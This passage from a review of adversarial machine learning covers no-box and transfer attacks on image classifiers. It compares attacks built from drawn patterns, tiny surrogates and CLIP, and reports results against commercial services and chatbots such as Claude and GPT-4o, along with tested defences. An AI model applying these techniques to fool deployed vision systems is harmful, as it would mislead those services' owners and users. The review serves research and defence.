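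Zhang and colleagues tested HIT on six defended victims at the more usual budget of 16/255. Three had been trained on adversarial images made with other networks, the method of Tramèr and colleagues. HIT raised the average error rate of these three from 2.2% to 56.9%, but a standard attack using four fully trained surrogates raised it to 65.3%. The other three had stronger adversarial training, and two of them also had layers that filter noise out of the network's features. Both attacks largely failed on this group, raising the average error rate from 11.6% to 16.9% with HIT and to 15.1% with the standard attack.

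These results also required some knowledge of the defence, and a no-box attacker would not know which kind of victim to expect. Zhang and colleagues used four large copies of the circle pattern against the first group and a single copy against the second because they had found that these worked best. Many small copies were much less effective, perhaps because a defended network filters out thin lines more easily.

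Ordinary surrogates hardly affect a defended victim at 4/255, the budget that RobustBench recommends. Djilani and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ten transfer attacks, and none changed more than 3% of its answers. LGV's success rate was 90% on the undefended version and 2.92% on the defended one. They criticise earlier research for testing transfer attacks with large budgets and undefended victims, a criticism that also applies to most of the no-box experiments.

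### Matching the surrogate's robustness to the victim's

A standard attacker can respond by using a surrogate that is also adversarially trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks* with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They adversarially trained 36 network designs and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. In the main experiment, they used four small designs (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet v2 and a small vision transformer) as surrogates to attack larger victims. The table gives the victims' average accuracy.

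| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

When the victim was adversarially trained, adversarially training the surrogate as well lowered the victim's accuracy by 35 points. That accuracy fell to 9.02% when both networks were convolutional. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features and so to share a weakness.

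Djilani and colleagues also found that robust surrogates helped against robust victims, but by only about 6 points on average at 4/255. One attack's success against a very robust transformer, Swin-L, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against ordinary victims, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates also raised success by 6 points, while Djilani and colleagues found that they lowered it by 35 points on average.

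The budgets may explain much of this disagreement. A robust network barely responds to tiny changes, so an attack on it has to make coarser changes, which need a larger budget. The surrogates also differed. Djilani and colleagues chose some of the most robust networks available, whereas Awad and colleagues used a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training that may have produced milder robustness. Milder robustness also worked best in the auto-encoders of Malik and colleagues.

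An attacker without queries cannot check whether the victim is robust, so a surrogate that works on both robust and non-robust victims is valuable. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes one candidate, DRA, which adjusts a trained surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of images in each category. DRA fooled the three ordinary convolutional victims 97% of the time and the four transformers 82%. On an adversarially trained victim, it reached 70.8%, compared with 60.9% for OPS and 39.7% for I-FGSM. The victim would probably make most of the errors counted for I-FGSM without any attack, since even the weakest attacks scored close to 40% on it.

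On adversarially trained victims, small surrogates thus have an advantage only over ordinary surrogates. No published test seems to compare them with a robust, fully trained surrogate on the same victims. The available figures suggest they would do worse, since Awad and colleagues reduced such victims' accuracy to 13.16% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, while ETF reduced it only to 26–29% at the much larger budget of 25.5/255.

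## Evidence from commercial systems and from real attackers

Nearly all the models attacked so far were public classifiers that researchers downloaded and ran themselves. A commercial service is closer to what a no-box attacker would face, because its owner keeps the model and the training data secret. The best-known test of a tiny surrogate on such a service used photographs of faces.

### Surrogates trained on ten faces

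A face-verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person by turning each into a code and checking whether the cosine similarity of the codes is above some threshold. Li and colleagues attacked two such networks, FaceNet and CosFace, both trained on the same public collection of faces. Using a perturbation budget of 0.1, they altered 2,110 photographs of more than 400 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. They trained each surrogate on ten photographs of two people.

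Since verification depends on the direction of the codes, they replaced the squared distances in their attack's loss with cosine similarities. If F(x) is the output of the surrogate's third-to-last layer for a face x, the loss is

−log [ exp(λ · cos(F(x), F(p_right))) / Σⱼ exp(λ · cos(F(x), F(pⱼ))) ],

where p_right is the prototype photograph of the right person, the sum runs over the prototypes of both people, and λ is the same constant as on ImageNet. Unlike on ImageNet, the prototype also passes through the network, so the attack compares features with features.

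The prototype surrogates beat a fully trained surrogate against FaceNet, even though they had only five decoders because ten photographs offer few prototypes. The results appear only as curves covering every possible threshold. Among the label-free tasks, rotation worked best on faces, while jigsaw failed despite being almost as good as rotation on ImageNet. The right task therefore depends on the kind of picture, and an attacker who cannot query the victim would have to guess which one to use. Labels are less of an obstacle with faces, because the attacker only needs to know which photographs show which person.

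### Clarifai's celebrity recogniser

Li and colleagues then attacked a celebrity recogniser run by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition as an online service. The recogniser identified every face correctly before the attack. For comparison, they also attacked it with ArcFace, a face-recognition network trained on millions of images. The table gives the recogniser's accuracy under attack.

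| Surrogate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder trained on ten photographs | 15.40% | 33.67% |
| ArcFace, trained on millions of photographs | 14.29% | 21.85% |

The two attacks are "on par", as the abstract puts it, only at the larger budget. When Li and colleagues cut the budget by a fifth, the auto-encoder attack weakened more, as it had on ImageNet, and the gap widened from 1 point to 12. At 16/255, the usual budget today, the gap would probably be even wider.

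An attack using a surrogate trained on ten photographs made a commercial system misidentify two thirds of the faces at the smaller budget. It is less clear how much the surrogate contributed, because the test did not compare it with a fixed pattern. In the 2026 face-compression experiment, such a pattern worked as well as an auto-encoder.

### Google Cloud Vision

Zhang and colleagues tried their drawn circles on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels images, using a budget of 16/255 and the settings from their ImageNet tests. For a photograph of a fish, the service's top labels changed from "Fish", "Fin", "Seafood", "Ray-finned fish" and "Marine biology" to "Reptile", "Turtle", "Terrestrial Animal", "Pattern" and "Art".

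The paper shows a few such examples but gives no success rate, so it establishes only that the attack can work on this service. The labels "Pattern" and "Art" describe the added circles better than the ImageNet classifiers' "shower curtain" did. Labels from a service with a wider range of them may therefore help its owner notice that someone has drawn on the picture.

Both tests show how one service behaved at one time. The company can replace its model without notice, and outsiders cannot inspect the model to see why an image fooled it. The researchers also uploaded the altered files directly. Someone trying to fool a system through its camera would have to print or display the picture, and the lens, lighting and angle could obscure small changes.

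### When an attacker has so little

A no-box attack makes sense only for an attacker who lacks better options. In their review *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker needs.

| What the attacker has | Levels |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attack | None; some or unlimited |
| The victim's answers to queries | The top label; scores for the top few labels; scores for all labels |
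| Similarity of the attacker's data to the victim's | No overlap; partial overlap; the same distribution |
| Amount of data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

They treat access to a ready-made model as a separate question, because such a model lets the attacker indirectly use the data it was trained on.

In this scheme, Li et al. and Sun et al. assume an attacker who makes no queries and has very little data, but of the best quality, drawn from the same distribution as the victim's. The review gives the example of someone attacking a face recogniser with a few pictures taken in the same setting as its training photographs. HIT, the attack with drawn circles, is the only one the review found that needs no queries, data or ready-made model.

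That combination is probably unusual. Suya and colleagues argue that most attackers could collect plenty of roughly similar pictures from the internet but could not sample from the victim's distribution. They found no attack designed for someone who has plenty of such data but cannot query the victim's model. Some later experiments, such as those with CDTA and by Jalwana and colleagues, come closer to this case.

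The assumption that the attacker cannot query the model is easier to justify. The review gives the example of a malware author who has to get past a victim's detector without being able to run it. Many image systems, however, reveal their decisions indirectly. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture to a website can see whether it stays up, which amounts to a query. The strict no-box setting fits best when the attacker gets only one attempt or cannot observe the outcome.

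Such an attacker also cannot tell from measurements on the surrogates when to stop refining an adversarial image. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, attacks fooled the surrogates completely almost at once, but success on the victim kept rising for much longer. The success rate of one targeted attack on a DenseNet rose from under 20% to nearly 80% as the attack continued. On an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept increasing.

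### The objection that anyone can download a good surrogate

An attacker who cannot use models trained on the victim's data can still download general models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions from 400 million pairs. Its image and text encoders give a picture and its description similar codes. An attacker who can download CLIP seems to have little reason to train an auto-encoder on twenty photographs.

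CLIP turns out to be a poor surrogate as it stands. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *MF-CLIP*, found that adversarial images made on it transferred less well than those made on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. (They are a different team from the designers of HIT.) Their explanation concerns the margin,

Δ = sim(x, y) − sim(x, y′),

where sim is the cosine similarity between the code of picture x and the code of a label, y is the right label and y′ a wrong one. CLIP separated cats from dogs clearly but left only narrow margins between breeds.

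They therefore trained CLIP further on labelled pictures of the same kind as the victim's. The similarity between a picture and its correct category is cos α, where α is the angle between the picture's features and the category. The loss replaces this with cos(α + m), where m is 0.15 radians, or about 8.6 degrees. At an angle of 60 degrees, the similarity is 0.50, but the loss treats it as 0.36, so training has to move the picture's features closer to the correct category to make up the difference. They then trained a generator against the improved model.

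At a perturbation budget of 16/255, this method lowered the accuracy of three victim models by an average of 56 points across seven datasets, including pets, food, cars and satellite images. AGS, the best earlier attack tested, lowered it by 41 points. On ImageNet, this method lowered the accuracy of three convolutional models by 57 to 60 points and that of a vision transformer by 25 points.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues conclude that improving the surrogate helps more than improving the attack algorithm, but another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They tested the improved CLIP with four existing attacks that search for a new perturbation for each picture. The best of these, DeCowA, lowered accuracy by an average of 20 points with an ImageNet surrogate and 26 with the improved CLIP. Most of the remaining 30-point gap must come from the generator or the way they trained it. PGA's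 designers also got better results from generators than from searches. *MF-CLIP* also mentions success on commercial services in its conclusion, but it reports no such test.

The method still needs images from the victim's domain, and it normally used a dataset's whole test set. With 199 labelled flower images, fewer than two per category, it lowered the three victims' accuracy by 21 to 30 points, about half as much as with the full set. That was a larger drop than any earlier attack in the comparison achieved on flowers. An attacker with access to CLIP can therefore use a handful of images to adapt a strong model instead of training a weak one.

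### One pattern for many services

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP without training it further. Its attack, UnivIntruder, produces a single pattern that should make a classifier label any photograph as a chosen category, such as "hen". The attacker needs the names of the victim model's categories and a public image dataset, but no images from the victim's domain.

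The method works with changes in CLIP's codes instead of the codes themselves. Adding the pattern T to a picture x of something called y moves the picture's code by

Dₓ = E_I(x + T) − E_I(x),

where E_I is the image encoder. Replacing the word y with the target word yₜ moves the text code by

D_t = E_T(yₜ) − E_T(y),

where E_T is the text encoder. The attacker adjusts T so that these two changes point the same way, and so that Dₓ points away from the changes that lead to the other categories. If all the public pictures have a slight blue tint, the tint affects both terms of Dₓ and largely cancels out.

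During training, the attack also randomly rotates, shifts, resizes and partly covers the pictures. This step mattered most, and without it the success rate against ImageNet victim models fell from 63–85% to 0.4–12%.

With a perturbation budget of 32/255, UnivIntruder made seven families of ImageNet classifiers classify images as "hen" 69.7% of the time on average. The best competing attack, which used a surrogate trained on ImageNet, reached 66.9%. At 16/255, the rates were 30.4% and 28.5%. Because these attacks were targeted, their success rates are hard to compare with those of the untargeted attacks described earlier.

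Xu and colleagues also uploaded 100 photographs, altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255, by hand to four image-search services and three chatbots. For image search, they counted results that showed a hen, something hen-like or another bird as successes. For chatbots, they counted answers that named the hen, even if the answer also named the real subject. The table compares these counts with a stricter count and with the best of four rival attacks.

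| Service | Success, as Xu and colleagues count it | Hen only | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google image search | 53% | Over 40% | 12% |
| Baidu image search | 84% | Over 40% | 23% |
| Taobao image search | 68% | Over 40% | 16% |
| JD image search | 79% | Over 40% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 52% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 16% | 11% |

The average of 69% is more than twice the attack's success rate on ImageNet classifiers at the same budget. Much of the difference probably comes from how success was counted. When Xu and colleagues counted an ImageNet classifier as fooled if "hen" was among its top five answers, the rate was 68%. Another reason may be that some services use image encoders that resemble CLIP. Newer models have since replaced the chatbots and may respond differently.

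The rival attacks used surrogates trained on ImageNet. Several of these attacks steered ImageNet classifiers well but rarely steered these services, another sign that a standard transfer attack works better when the surrogate and the victim share training data. In the paper's example, though, two rivals made Claude mistake a monkey for a chicken or a cat, so the rival attacks may have caused more errors of other kinds than the table suggests.

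### Are there domains that general models do not cover?

Defenders of the tiny-surrogate setting can reply that a specialised or secret domain may have no suitable model to download. Suya and colleagues suggest this for security-critical fields but do not test it.

Results on faces give some support to the idea that a few images can fill gaps in a general model. Xu and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognises 83 celebrities. The attack worked poorly when they described the targets by name, because CLIP, the general model it used, contains little information about what individual people look like. One photograph of each person worked better, and four of each raised the success rate above 90%. However, those photographs came from the victim classifier's own training data, which the no-box rules forbid, and the attack also used a public collection of 200,000 other faces.

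Working in an unusual domain did not protect land-use classifiers for satellite pictures. The method of Zhang, Qiu and colleagues lowered their accuracy by about 92 points, its best result on any dataset. Older attacks that relied only on ImageNet still lowered it by up to 83 points.

Many images from both domains are still publicly available online. A better test would use pictures that rarely appear on the web, such as those from a factory's inspection cameras or a military sensor, and compare a downloaded model with a surrogate trained on twenty such pictures. The reply remains plausible for such domains, but these experiments do not establish it.

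### What attackers do in practice

For *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Suya and colleagues cite the Apruzzese paper for the finding that attackers prefer methods that are cheap, effective and easy to automate.

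This makes attacks with tiny surrogates seem less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against drawn patterns, which need no gradients. Research on other kinds of detectors makes a similar distinction. For systems that detect intruders in network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers blind changes the most practical attack because they need no queries or knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers might try random changes and keep the best, though they would need some model to score each attempt.

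Catalogues of "real-world" attacks can include academic tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. It found that in some, academics had attacked a live product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The tests on Clarifai and Google fit that description. They show that the services were vulnerable, but not that anyone had a motive to exploit them.

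The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence of safety. An attacker who sends many queries leaves many nearly identical pictures in the service's records, while a no-box attacker sends one picture that the system gets wrong, which the owner might take for an ordinary mistake. Much of this evidence also dates from 2023 and concerns malware and network traffic, which attackers cannot alter as freely as a photograph.

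### What secrecy and query limits can do

Keeping a model secret still makes it harder to attack, especially when the changes to the image must be small. Against adversarially trained models, no attack without access to the model was nearly as effective as a white-box attack. Li and colleagues were right that secrecy alone is inadequate, but their strongest evidence concerns large changes.

How much secrecy protects a model depends on what its owner hides. Hiding the training data does little against an attack that uses a drawn pattern, and hiding the list of categories hardly hindered UnivIntruder. When Xu and colleagues gave the attacker paraphrases of the category names, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", its success rate fell by less than 5 points. Adding a thousand irrelevant categories to the list did not reliably help the defender either. Hiding which public backbone the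 model uses protects it more, at least if the owner trained only the last layers.

Query limits stop attackers from estimating gradients through thousands of requests, but they work less well against attackers who also have a surrogate. Xu and colleagues started a query attack on a ResNet-50 from UnivIntruder's pattern, which cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. The attack succeeded within 12 queries on half of the images. In a test by Suya and colleagues with four surrogates, trying transfer first and sending queries only for the images where it failed cut the average from 2,317 queries to 117.

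A limit high enough for ordinary users may therefore also be high enough for this kind of attacker. But both tests used strong surrogates. A surrogate trained on twenty photographs would give a worse starting point, and neither paper measured how much worse.

### Defences tested against these attacks

Owners can also try to make a model harder to fool through adversarial training. When Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on thirteen adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, it forced its chosen answer between 15% and 30% of the time, compared with well over 90% on most ordinary classifiers. But the attack still cut the hardened classifiers' average accuracy from 91% to 60%. The method of Zhang, Qiu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by only 12 to 15 percentage points.

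Other defences act when the classifier receives a picture, without changing how it was trained. DiffPure adds noise to the picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. IG-Defense adjusts the most important units in the network. TPAP adds a counter-perturbation made with one step of FGSM. The table gives ImageNet results before and after each defence.

| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures | Attacker's chosen answer |
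|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.1% → 64.8% | 5.8% → 27.4% | 79.1% → 18.7% |
| IG-Defense | 76.2% → 52.3% | 5.1% → 31.3% | 83.4% → 11.2% |
| TPAP | 69.8% → 32.4% | 7.5% → 5.2% | 70.6% → 0.6% |

The last column makes the defences look better than they are. With TPAP, the attacker could almost never make the classifier give a chosen answer, but the classifier still got about 95% of the altered pictures wrong, which is enough for an attacker who wants any error at all. DiffPure reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures the least, but the classifier still got most of the altered ones wrong.

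Detection may be more promising than correction for some of these attacks, because large perturbations leave traces, as the detector tests with ETF showed. GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer in 24% of cases, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But a method that checks whether a picture's code stays stable under changes such as blurring and compression could not separate UnivIntruder's images from clean ones. The owner would also need a way to handle flagged pictures, such as sending them to a person.

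Only a few of these defences have been tested on images made with a tiny surrogate, so their value against that attacker is partly a guess. Before releasing a model, its owner can at least run an easy test with drawn patterns, by applying HIT to sample pictures and measuring how far accuracy falls at each perturbation budget.
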